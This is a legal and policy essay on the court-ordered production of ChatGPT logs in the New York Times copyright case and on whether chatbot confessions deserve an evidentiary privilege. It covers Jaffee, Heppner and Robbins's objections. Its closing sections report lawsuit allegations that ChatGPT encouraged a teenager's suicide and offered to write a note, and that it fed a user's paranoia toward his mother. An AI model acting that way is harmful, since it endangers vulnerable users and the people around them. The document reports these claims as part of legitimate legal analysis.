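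The publishers' best argument was that OpenAI's own defence had made ordinary conversations relevant. OpenAI says that training on news articles is fair use, a US rule that permits some copying without permission. Whether the rule applies depends partly on whether the new product competes with the original. If OpenAI argues that people mostly use ChatGPT for things other than news, a conversation about cooking or suicidal thoughts becomes evidence on that point because it is unrelated to news.

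The publishers also did not want to rely on a search run by their opponent. Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog, explains that if one side controls the search tool, the other may be unable to check that the results are complete or to test a different theory. The publishers objected, too, that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy.

In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *The New York Times OpenAI Legal Fight Is Getting Mean*, the Times said that no user's privacy was at risk and noted that OpenAI itself would anonymise the sample. A protective order also limits who can see the conversations and how they can use them. Only the publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants were to have access, and OpenAI says its controls are designed to prevent them from copying or printing irrelevant chats.

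Stein sided with the publishers. He found that Wang had done enough to protect users by cutting the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, requiring de-identification, and relying on the protective order. He also accepted that logs unrelated to the publishers' articles could be relevant to fair use, and said that no authority required Wang to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. He distinguished *Rajaratnam* because it involved secret and possibly illegal wiretaps, whereas ChatGPT users had voluntarily given their words to a company that lawfully kept them.

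Some of these safeguards protect users better than others. The smaller sample affects fewer people but does not protect those still in it. Someone who knew the nurse in a small town could still recognise her from a de-identified chat, but the protective order makes it unlikely that such a person would read it. That protection could weaken if either side filed her conversation as a public exhibit. OpenAI says it will object to any use that could further harm users' privacy.

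Stein's reasoning also applies less well to chats that users have deleted. He relied partly on OpenAI having kept the sampled conversations in the normal course of its business. If a chat exists only because a court blocked its deletion, the user could argue that she had withdrawn whatever permission she gave by typing it. Stein did not have to decide this question because the publishers were not asking for the chats held from April to September 2025.

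A district judge can overturn this kind of order by a magistrate judge only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the district judge found Wang's orders were neither. He did not decide that she had struck the best possible balance.

A narrower production might have met most of the publishers' needs. OpenAI offered data classifying how people used ChatGPT across the sample, which would have shown what share of conversations concerned news, health or cooking. The publishers could have asked to read a few thousand chats to check the categories, and a neutral expert could have searched the rest for their articles. This approach might have failed if the articles were hard to find, since a keyword search could miss a passage that the chatbot had closely paraphrased.

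### How many crisis conversations were in the sample

OpenAI has published rates of suicidal thoughts and intent for users and messages, but the sample consists of conversations. Someone who sends 100 messages in a week and mentions suicidal intent in one of them counts fully towards the share of users but contributes only one flagged message in 100. The 0.15% rate for weekly users counts only explicit signs, while the 0.05% rate for messages also includes implicit ones.

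The share of messages can be converted into a share of conversations with the formula

share of conversations = share of messages × n ÷ k

where n is the average number of messages in a conversation and k is the average number of flagged messages in a crisis conversation. OpenAI did not publish n or k with its rates, so the table assumes an average of eight messages per conversation and tries three values for k.

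| Flagged messages per crisis conversation | Share of conversations | Crisis conversations in 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02% | 4,000 |
| 8 | 0.05% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 40,000 |

Starting from the share of users with suicidal intent gives a similar estimate. If the average user has five conversations a week, and each user with suicidal intent has one crisis conversation in that time, 0.03% of conversations would qualify, or 6,000 in the sample.

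A reasonable estimate is therefore about 10,000 conversations with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, though the true number could be a few thousand or several tens of thousands. Perhaps a fifth as many would show signs of psychosis or mania, and some conversations would show both.

The estimate assumes that OpenAI's detector is roughly accurate and that its October 2025 rates also apply to 2022–2024, when ChatGPT had fewer users and people may have used it differently. It also assumes that people delete crisis conversations no more often than other conversations. If they delete them more often, the sample contains fewer than estimated, because OpenAI drew it from chats it still had.

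Even the lowest figure in the table is more than three times the publishers' highest estimate of relevant conversations. If the sample contained 10,000 crisis conversations, there would be between eight and 50 of them for every conversation likely to involve the publishers' articles.

If OpenAI had 20 billion eligible conversations, the chance that any particular one was in the sample was one in 1,000. But someone with 500 conversations would have had about a 39% chance that at least one was included.

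### Another 88 million logs

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these logs predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reciting protected books and articles. The publishers might therefore find more recited text in them than in later chats.

The publishers say that OpenAI compiled two datasets, one of 78 million conversations and one of 10 million, for an internal project that tested how often ChatGPT recited articles. They say it had collected the larger one by June 2023. OpenAI called the datasets unrepresentative and objected to the burden of producing them. In May 2026 the company said that the publishers had been able to inspect the larger dataset since April 2025, on a machine set up for examining training data.

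If the estimate for the sample also applied to these logs, they would contain about 44,000 crisis conversations. But OpenAI objects that the logs are unrepresentative, which makes this figure much less reliable, and some conversations may be in both the sample and the logs.

OpenAI's deletion rules exempt de-identified copies. If the company had copied a crisis conversation into a de-identified dataset before the user deleted the original, the copy could have survived without any court order, and the user would have had no way of knowing it existed.

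### The dispute over sanctions

The publishers had already accused OpenAI of failing to preserve logs, and Lidgett (2026) reported on that dispute in January in *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL*. In March, Wang put off a decision on sanctions, or penalties for misconduct. The publishers filed a much longer motion on 9 July.

The news publishers suing OpenAI accuse it of telling the court for two years that it could not efficiently search its training data or logs for their articles, when it already had tools to do so. They rely mainly on testimony from OpenAI's designated witness, much of which is redacted in the public version of the motion. They also say that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, including chats that users had deleted or chosen not to save.

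The publishers also complain that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the conversations they had selected for the sample because it had since deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that ChatGPT's logs show substantial recitation of their work. They also want the jury to be told of that finding and OpenAI to pay some of their legal costs.

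In AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected with the case. In its formal reply in August, OpenAI said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence, and accused the publishers of trying to avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the publishers had based their motion on routine discovery practices.

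The court does not appear to have ruled on the July motion. OpenAI's chronology of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, listed no ruling in late November 2026, although a company might be slow to add a ruling against it. The court had also not decided by 2 November whether OpenAI's training was fair use, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

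The publishers' allegations could support either side of the privacy dispute. If OpenAI misled the court about its search tools, the publishers had good reason not to trust it to choose which chats they saw. But if those tools worked, OpenAI could have found the relevant conversations without exposing millions of others.

A severe penalty would give other chatbot companies a strong reason to stop deleting chats as soon as someone sues them, whatever they have promised their users. They could avoid much of this conflict by storing less. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data. The hold did not affect business customers with a no-storage agreement, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to keep.

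OpenAI said in November 2025 that it planned to encrypt messages on users' devices so that the company could not read them. If users alone held the keys, OpenAI could not give a court readable copies of their chats or train on the stored text.

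## The case for making chatbot disclosures confidential in court

An evidentiary privilege could keep a chat out of court even if the company had a readable copy. Patients in the United States have such a privilege for what they tell a psychotherapist, and some people want a similar one for what users tell a chatbot.

Supporters mainly argue that people in distress will say less if a court can later read their words, and that any help that depends on frankness will suffer. The Supreme Court accepted this argument for therapy in 1996, though a dissenting justice complained about the lack of evidence.

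### Why conversations with a therapist are privileged

The federal privilege comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). In June 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed Ricky Allen while answering a call about a fight. She said he was about to stab another man, but his relatives testified that he was unarmed. Redmond then had about 50 counselling sessions with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker.

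The administrator of Allen's estate sued and asked for Beyer's notes to cross-examine Redmond. The trial judge ordered Redmond and Beyer to hand over the notes, but they refused. The judge then told the jurors they could presume that the notes would have hurt Redmond's case, and the jury awarded $545,000. An appeals court threw out the verdict, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision by seven votes to two.

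People must normally give a court any relevant evidence they have, but Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets federal judges recognise exceptions in the light of "reason and experience". Writing for the Supreme Court majority in Jaffee v. Redmond (1996), Justice John Paul Stevens argued that a doctor can often treat a physical illness by examining the patient and running tests, but a therapist depends on what the patient is willing to say, so even the possibility of disclosure could interfere with treatment. He added that society benefits from its members' mental health.

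Stevens thought courts would lose little evidence in return, because without a privilege, patients would avoid saying anything damaging. He also pointed out that all 50 states had already passed some form of psychotherapist privilege.

The appeals court would have let judges override the privilege when the need for evidence outweighed the patient's privacy. The Supreme Court rejected this, reasoning that a patient has to know when she speaks whether the privilege will protect what she says.

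The privilege covers only confidential communications with a licensed psychotherapist during diagnosis or treatment, and the patient can waive it. Stevens wrote in a footnote that the privilege would have to give way if a therapist could prevent serious harm only by disclosing what a patient had said. Courts have since disagreed about this, according to *Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege*, a chapter in an evidence treatise. Some recognise an exception for dangerous patients, while others hold that a therapist may have to warn someone without also having to testify.

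State law usually decides whether conversations with a therapist stay confidential in disputes such as custody cases, and exceptions vary by state. Some states remove the protection when patients rely on their mental condition in a lawsuit, for example by claiming damages for depression. So even if the law treated a chatbot like a therapist, a user who sued her employer for emotional distress might have to hand over her chats.

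Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, saying the privilege would cause "occasional injustice" because someone might be unable to prove a valid claim or defence. He doubted that many patients think about lawsuits when they talk to a therapist, and asked how psychotherapy had become a thriving practice before the privilege existed. The majority had referred to studies in the briefs of two professional associations but had not described their results.

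Scalia also asked why therapists should be special. People have always taken their troubles to parents, friends and bartenders, and none of those conversations is legally privileged.

### Extending the argument to chatbots

1. The law should keep a type of conversation out of evidence if the benefits of confidentiality outweigh the evidence lost.
2. Therapy meets this test because patients must be frank to get help, and they are franker when their words are confidential.
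3. Many people now go to chatbots for the same kind of help, and they too must be frank to get it.
4. They will hold back if courts can read their chats.
5. Courts would therefore gain little evidence by refusing to protect the chats.
6. So the law should protect them as well.

The third premise has some support in *Jaffee*. The Court extended the privilege to social workers partly because they treat many people who cannot afford a psychiatrist. It saw no public purpose in protecting the clients of expensive therapists but not those of cheaper ones. Many chatbot users are in a similar position. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. About half said professional help was too expensive or otherwise out of reach.

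But the social workers had licences they could lose, whereas no licensing board can discipline ChatGPT. Leading models also still miss necessary steps when they respond to a suicidal user. Scalia's objection is harder to answer here too, because a chatbot has no more professional standing than a friend. Supporters could reply that a friend does not store an exact transcript for years. The transcript makes exposure worse for the user, but it is also better evidence than a friend's memory.

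The fourth and fifth premises are about how people behave. If users confide just as much without a privilege, protecting the chats deprives the court of evidence that would exist anyway.

### Altman's "AI privilege"

On 5 June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the company had been thinking about the need for "something like 'AI privilege'" and that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor" (quoted in Roth and Wexler, *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, 2026). On a podcast the following month, he said that young people use ChatGPT like a therapist or life coach but without a therapist's confidentiality, according to a report cited in Vyas's *Confidentiality of AI Conversations*.

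OpenAI has an interest in such a privilege. Altman posted about it two days after the company asked a judge to set aside the order to keep deleted chats. A privilege would give OpenAI a legal reason to refuse expensive demands for logs and let it promise users more privacy. It could also make it harder for people suing OpenAI to obtain other users' chats as evidence of how ChatGPT behaves.

Scalia complained in *Jaffee* that the Court had received 14 briefs in favour of the privilege, most of them from groups such as the American Psychiatric Association, and none against it. Those asking for protection for chatbot conversations include a company that holds the records.

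A company can be right to propose a rule that benefits it, but its self-interest makes the details important. Altman's post did not say who would control the privilege or what exceptions it would have. If only the user could invoke or waive it, as a patient can, she could still use her own chats against OpenAI. If OpenAI could invoke it on its own behalf, the company might be able to hide evidence of its failures.

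A privilege also restricts only the use of chats as evidence, so OpenAI could still store them, let staff read them and train models on them unless another law prohibited this.

### Gilman's exceptions

The historian Nils Gilman offered a more detailed plan in an essay for The New York Times, which DT Next reprinted as *Chatbot confessions*. His "AI interaction privilege" would cover conversations in which someone seeks counsel or works through their emotions. Users could mark a session as protected in the app's settings or claim the privilege later if the context supported it.

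Gilman would make two exceptions. Courts could obtain chats in which someone used AI to plan or commit a crime or fraud, and a company would have to disclose a chat if it reasonably believed the user was an immediate danger to herself or others, or had already caused harm.

Gilman applies these rules to Jonathan Rinderknecht, whom prosecutors accused of starting a fire that later became the deadly Palisades fire in Los Angeles. Rinderknecht pleaded not guilty. The federal complaint cites his ChatGPT conversations, including a question about whether someone is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire, and an earlier remark that burning a Bible had felt "amazing". Gilman would not protect the question, which he compares to a web search. He would protect the remark, because it was neither a plan for a crime nor an imminent threat.

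The exception for danger would remove protection from the conversations that most need it. A woman who tells ChatGPT that she is about to kill herself is an immediate danger to herself, so OpenAI would have to disclose her chat. Gilman does not say who would receive it. Sending it to an ambulance service might save her life, but giving it to her husband's lawyer in a custody case would not. Gilman could fix this by allowing a warning but keeping the chat out of evidence, as some courts do for therapists.

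Gilman's exception for past harm is broader still. His rule would not protect a user who wanted to talk about having hit her child. Scalia doubted that patients would gain much from a promise of confidentiality that did not apply once they mentioned a harmful act.

Users may not benefit much from the app setting either, since someone in a crisis is unlikely to turn it on first. If she has to claim the privilege later, a judge must decide whether she was seeking emotional help or information, and she cannot know the outcome when she types. The Supreme Court rejected case-by-case balancing for therapists because of this kind of uncertainty. A company could reduce the uncertainty by protecting every conversation that its software identifies as a crisis, but the software would make mistakes.

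Gilman says the psychotherapist privilege was formally recognised only in 1996, and sees it as an example of the law adapting to new forms of trust. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege that year, but every state legislature had already done so, and the Court relied heavily on their agreement. Gilman cites no comparable agreement about chatbots. The history therefore better supports asking state legislatures to create a chatbot privilege than asking a federal judge to do it.

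### Arguments about legal advice

Most of the 2026 scholarship on confidential chats concerns people who ask a chatbot about the law. Roth and Wexler, law professors at Berkeley and Columbia, argue that existing rules protect some of these conversations. Attorney-client privilege can cover what a client tells an interpreter or accountant, even one she chose herself, if that helper is necessary, or at least highly useful, for getting advice from a lawyer. They say courts should apply the same test when a client uses a chatbot to organise her thoughts before meeting her lawyer.

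This argument depends on the user eventually consulting a lawyer. By analogy, a patient who used a chatbot to prepare for a session with her therapist might claim protection, but Roth and Wexler do not argue for this. Someone who talks to a chatbot instead of a therapist would have no professional relationship for the chatbot to assist.

Roth and Wexler also rely on the work-product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit. Vyas focuses on it too, and wants fuller protection for people who represent themselves and use AI because they can't afford a lawyer. The doctrine would rarely protect a conversation about suicidal thoughts, since few people have such conversations to prepare for a lawsuit.

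Two of their points do apply more widely. Roth and Wexler note that any federal district judge could recognise a new AI privilege under Rule 501, using the test from *Jaffee*. Vyas suggests that judges could, as a last resort, exclude AI conversations under Rule 403, which lets them keep out relevant evidence if risks such as unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its value. The rule isn't limited to legal advice, so a judge might use it to exclude an old message about self-harm that would mainly turn the jury against the user. By then, however, the other side's lawyers would probably have read the message in discovery.

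### United States v. Heppner

Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) decided *United States v. Heppner* in February. He believed it was the first case in the country about whether these privileges protect a person's chats with a public AI system during a criminal investigation. Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, an executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. Heppner had used Claude to work out a possible defence after learning that he was a target of the investigation. He later shared the results with his lawyers, who had not asked him to use Claude.

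Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the documents. The table shows how his reasons might apply to someone who told Claude about suicidal thoughts.

| Rakoff's reason | Would it apply to a mental health disclosure? |
|---|---|
| Claude is not a lawyer | Yes. It is not a licensed psychotherapist either |
| Recognised privileges require a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional | Yes. Rakoff applied this to all recognised privileges |
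| Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on chats and disclose them to others | Yes, if the company has a similar policy, though critics dispute this reason |
| Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, which says it cannot give any | Mostly not. The user wants help from the chatbot itself, though a court might cite a disclaimer that it is not a therapist |
| Heppner did not prepare the documents at his lawyers' request, and they did not reveal his lawyers' strategy | No. This concerns preparation for a legal case |

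The requirement of a human relationship would be the biggest obstacle to a mental health privilege, because a company could not meet it by improving its privacy policy. Judge Rakoff took the requirement from an article by the law professor Ira Robbins, who opposes an AI privilege. Other judges do not have to follow Rakoff, and a legislature could create a privilege without this requirement.

His reasoning about confidentiality is easier to challenge. The New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege* notes that email and cloud storage companies commonly reserve similar rights, yet lawyers may use their services for confidential material if they take reasonable precautions. It says courts should look at who could actually read a conversation, and not treat a company's honest statement that it obeys court orders as proof that the user gave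 up her privacy. But it accepts that the comparison may be imperfect, because a chatbot has to engage with a message's content in a way that an email service does not.

The New York City Bar Association also distinguishes the trained model from the stored log. It considers a model unlikely to reproduce one user's message to a stranger, so training alone should not count as making the message public. Roth and Wexler similarly argue that a client need only take reasonable steps to keep a conversation private. If courts follow Rakoff instead, allowing a company to train on a chat could weaken the user's claim that it was confidential. Someone who agreed to share her crisis conversation to help others might then find it harder to keep it out of court.

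Talking to a chatbot about therapy could also expose what was said in therapy. Rakoff wrote in a footnote that even if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. Patients can likewise waive the therapist privilege by voluntarily telling a third party what they told their therapist. Roth and Wexler take a narrower view of waiver. In their example, a client confesses to his lawyer and then writes the confession in his diary. The police can use the diary, but they still can't make the lawyer testify. On that view, a patient who told ChatGPT about a therapy session would expose the chat but not her therapist's notes.

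Rakoff said that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent. A licensed therapist who asked a patient to use a particular chatbot between sessions could make a similar argument, and it would be stronger if the therapist's contract with the chatbot company kept the chats private.

### What other courts have protected

Several judges have protected chats, on the day of Rakoff's ruling or since, but always because the user was preparing a legal case. The law firm Dechert describes *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a federal judge in Michigan refused to make a woman who was representing herself hand over information about her use of AI. A federal magistrate judge in Colorado took a similar view in March. In June, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), a Texas judge read ChatGPT conversations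 privately and ruled that they could qualify as work product even though the user was not a lawyer. The same month, The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reported that a New York state judge had quashed a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research.

No reported ruling appears to have decided whether someone can withhold a therapy-like conversation with a general-purpose chatbot. The judges in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to produce a sample that probably included thousands of crisis conversations, but they were not deciding a claim of therapist privilege. Lubbe and Epstein (2025), in *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy*, treat it as settled that therapy notes are privileged and chatbot transcripts are not. Most courts would probably rule this way now, since *Jaffee* protects communications with licensed therapists.

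Suppose a woman in a custody dispute asks ChatGPT how to answer her husband's claim that she is an unfit mother, and an hour later tells it that she wants to die. A judge might protect the first conversation as preparation for the case but, oddly, let her husband's lawyer read the second.

Even a strong privilege would not stop police from getting a chat. Roth and Wexler report that courts have consistently refused to let privilege claims block search warrants for online accounts. In June 2026, a federal judge rejected such a challenge to a warrant for a defendant's ChatGPT conversations. Privilege limits what investigators can do after the search. The government often has a separate team remove protected material before investigators see the rest, so someone would still read the crisis conversation. The Stored Communications Act also restricts what some online services may disclose.

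### Do people say less without confidentiality?

The best evidence that promises of confidentiality affect what people say comes from medicine. In a 1997 experiment, Carol Ford and colleagues had 562 Californian teenagers listen to a recording of a doctor's appointment. In some versions, the doctor promised confidentiality. The promise raised the share who said they would tell the doctor about sensitive subjects, including mental health, from 39% to 46.5%, and the share willing to return for care from 53% to 67%.

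These effects are useful but modest, and the teenagers were reacting to an imaginary appointment. They also heard a doctor's promise, which is easier to notice than a rule of evidence. In the early 1980s, Daniel Shuman and Myron Weiner surveyed patients, therapists and judges in Texas and found little sign that the psychotherapist privilege affected whether people sought therapy or what they said there. Patients seemed to rely mostly on the therapist's own discretion.

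Both results could be right. People may care a lot about whether their therapist will gossip or tell their parents, but rarely think about a subpoena. If so, Stevens was right that therapy depends on trust, and Scalia was right that patients don't often worry about lawsuits.

News about official access to private records can change behaviour. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell sharply after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance became public. People did not need to know the details of surveillance law to become more cautious. Most people lose little by not reading about terrorism, but someone in despair at 2am who avoids a chatbot may have nobody else to talk to.

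### What chatbot users believe

Three interview studies show what some users think happens to their chats. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 people in August and September 2024. They left "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid attracting people unusually concerned about it.

Seven participants believed that HIPAA or similar rules protected their conversations. One assumed that the terms she had accepted included confidentiality, because she had always signed such documents with a therapist. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used their data, and 13 said they never read privacy policies.

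Ten participants protected themselves by leaving out or disguising details. One woman aged 65 to 74 asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a character in a book. As a group, they said these precautions made them much more comfortable sharing their feelings. This gives some support to the idea that people disclose more when they feel safe, but it also suggests users can get part of the benefit without a legal privilege.

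The other 11 took no precautions. Some trusted the company, while five thought precautions were pointless. Seven knew there might be some harm but wanted immediate relief. Five hoped their conversations would help improve the AI for others. Those five might be glad to have a chat used for training but appalled to see it in court, so asking users only whether they care about "privacy" would miss the difference.

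In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom kept diaries for four weeks. Participants said they told chatbots things they would not tell another person because the conversations felt private and free of judgement. One valued the lack of "recourse" for his honest thoughts, although a court could order their disclosure.

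Knowing more about companies' data practices did not reliably make participants more worried or more careful. Several kept confiding in chatbots but chose Claude over ChatGPT because what they understood about Anthropic's privacy protections made them trust it more.

For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United Kingdom with mental health conditions, all of whom had previously had therapy. The participants did not discuss privacy in detail. Some left out identifying information, while others told a chatbot things they were uncomfortable telling their therapist. Only the therapist had a legal duty of confidentiality, so legal protection was clearly not what made these participants more open with the chatbot. They seem to have cared more about being judged.

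These 59 people can't represent hundreds of millions of users. More importantly, the researchers interviewed only people who already used chatbots for support, so they missed anyone who had stayed away for fear of exposure. Vecchione and colleagues also excluded people in acute distress, and many of Purohit and Heuer's participants said they would turn to a human in a suicidal crisis. None of the studies can measure how many people keep quiet because a court might read their chats.

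### When people confide by mistake

Someone may tell a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts because she wrongly believes the law keeps the chat confidential, so her openness does not show that confidentiality is unimportant. She may be counting on HIPAA, but even if it applied, it would not necessarily keep the chat out of court.

Her mistake weakens the argument that courts lose little by protecting chats. Stevens assumed that without a privilege, much of the damaging evidence would never exist, but it does exist if users speak freely anyway.

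A simple model shows how much depends on what users know. Suppose 1,000 people have thoughts they might tell a chatbot. Let *a* be the share who know that a court could obtain the chat, *w* the share of those people who keep quiet for that reason, and *r* the share of the quiet ones whom a privilege would reassure. Then

extra people who speak because of the privilege = 1,000 × a × w × r

The table assumes that *w* is 20% and *r* is 50%. These figures are hypothetical, since nobody has measured them for chatbots.

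| Share who know about court access | Keep quiet without a privilege | Speak because of the privilege | Would have spoken anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 10 | 980 |
| 30% | 60 | 30 | 940 |
| 80% | 160 | 80 | 840 |

When few people know that courts can obtain their chats, a privilege protects many conversations that would have happened anyway and encourages only a few new ones. It becomes more useful as awareness spreads, which probably happens each time a chat is reported in a criminal case. Most of the chats in the last column would never matter to any lawsuit, so much less evidence is lost than the number of protected chats suggests. But ten more people speaking openly about suicide could also matter a great deal if some of them get help as a result.

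A chatbot company could measure part of this by adapting Ford's experiment. It could ask consenting adults who are not in crisis to discuss a personal problem after reading one of three notices. One would state that a court could obtain the chat, another would state that the law protects it, and the third would not mention courts. Researchers could then compare how much each group disclosed. The notices would have to be true, so the second would require a real protection, such as software that keeps the chat on the participant's device.

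Until someone measures this, the companies could correct users' mistakes themselves. Therapists' ethical codes require them to explain the limits of confidentiality at the start of treatment. Nine of the participants Kwesi and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to recognise conversations about mental health and offer privacy warnings or temporary chats. A warning would be more honest than letting people rely on a protection they don't have, but it might also deter someone who has nobody else to tell. If a privilege covered these conversations, the company could tell her that her disclosures had legal protection.

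Supporters can also defend a privilege without claiming that it changes how people behave. Roth and Wexler describe a theory, developed by Edward Imwinkelried, that privileges protect people's dignity by giving them a private space in which to consult someone they trust. This could justify protecting a crisis conversation even if the user would have typed the same things without a privilege. But the law does not protect a private diary in the same way, so supporters would have to explain why the same confession deserves more protection when someone types it to a chatbot. Their best answer may be that a chatbot, unlike a diary, can prompt the user to say more.

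## The case for keeping chat records available as evidence

A chatbot's replies can harm the person confiding in it. If a user dies or attacks someone, the chat log may be the only record of what the chatbot said. People who oppose a legal privilege for these conversations want courts to be able to read that record, even when the company wants to keep it private.

### Robbins's argument against a privilege

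The law professor Ira Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, makes the fullest case. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Courts need all the relevant evidence, so a privilege is justified only when secrecy is necessary to sustain a valuable human relationship.
2. The professional privileges cover people such as therapists and lawyers, who have a duty to keep secrets and can lose their licences for breaking it.
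3. A chatbot has no such duty, and its maker can change the privacy terms.
4. Nobody has shown that people need a privilege before they will confide in a chatbot.
5. Courts could not draw a workable line around the conversations that deserve protection.
6. So courts should not create a privilege for them.

Robbins says the law grants privilege to relationships, not functions. A calculator does some of an accountant's work, but nobody proposes a privilege for calculators. Diaries can be as intimate as any chat, and courts handle them with protective orders and redactions.

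Robbins's fifth premise is that people use chatbots for many purposes at once. In one sitting, someone might ask for a recipe, complain about her husband and then say she can't go on. Unlike a therapy session, such a chat has no clear beginning or end and no professional in the room, so a judge would have to sort it line by line. Robbins thinks a "therapy mode" would not solve the problem, because people would relabel other conversations to fit. A business could even run damaging material through a chatbot to claim it was privileged.

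The third premise is less secure, because a legislature could impose a duty of confidentiality on chatbot companies. Robbins himself proposes laws that would do much of this, with short retention periods, training on sensitive conversations only if the user opts in, and disclosure under a judge's supervision when someone's life or safety is at stake. A company bound by such laws would be more like a therapist, though it still would not satisfy his demand for a human relationship.

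Supporters of a privilege bear the burden of proof under the fourth premise, and they can't meet it with the interview studies of chatbot users. Robbins thinks the loss of evidence would far outweigh any small gain in frankness.

He also warns that a privilege would protect companies and harm the public. Regulators need to see how chatbots behave, but a company could advertise its product as a confidential therapist and then use the privilege to resist scrutiny of its design. Giving the user sole control of the privilege would reduce this danger, but she could still withhold her chats from people she had harmed.

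Robbins adds that chat records can be altered or invented, and that a privilege would make this harder to expose. Faked screenshots are a good reason to let a court check the company's own copy, and a reason for judges to be careful with any chat presented without that copy.

### What the logs could prove about ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to kill himself. They could quote his conversations with the chatbot in their complaint because they had found them on his phone.

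OpenAI responded in November that a "full reading" of his chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

OpenAI says the parents' complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public cannot read them, and says it limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI had not explained the final hours of Adam's life. Storyboard18 reports that ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him during those hours and offered to write a suicide note.

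Both accounts could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still encourage a suicide on the final night, so a jury would need to read the conversations in order. The seal protects a dead boy's private words, but it prevents outsiders from checking OpenAI's count against what ChatGPT wrote.

OpenAI also used the log against the family, citing what Adam had told ChatGPT about his mental health as part of its argument that something else caused his death.

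In the Connecticut case, the victim's estate says it could not get the full chat log. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his paranoia and convinced him that she was a threat to his life. Fortune (2025) reported that in chats that were already public, ChatGPT told Soelberg he had "awakened" it into consciousness. None of those chats showed him discussing killing himself or his mother.

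According to Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*, the estate says in its complaint that OpenAI declined to provide the complete chat history, citing a separate confidentiality agreement. The missing conversations might show ChatGPT turning the user against his mother or repeatedly telling him to see a doctor. Without them, the estate had to begin its case with whatever was public, though it can still ask for the rest in discovery.

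A privilege controlled by the user could make chat records harder to obtain as evidence. In California, a dead patient's personal representative takes over the psychotherapist privilege. If the same rule applied to chatbots, Soelberg's estate could release his chats, but his mother's estate could not obtain them without his estate's consent or an exception. Hagens Berman, the law firm for Soelberg's estate, announced in *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut* that the estate had filed its own federal lawsuit on 29 December 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that in April 2026 a judge refused to throw the lawsuit out over the parallel state case. Relatives on both sides of a family might agree to share the chats, but a stranger injured by a user could not count on such an agreement.

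### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. One lawsuit described in NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) alleges that an automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". It also alleges that a safety team then reviewed the chats and urged managers to notify the authorities, but that company leaders only deactivated the account. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees had debated whether to contact the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

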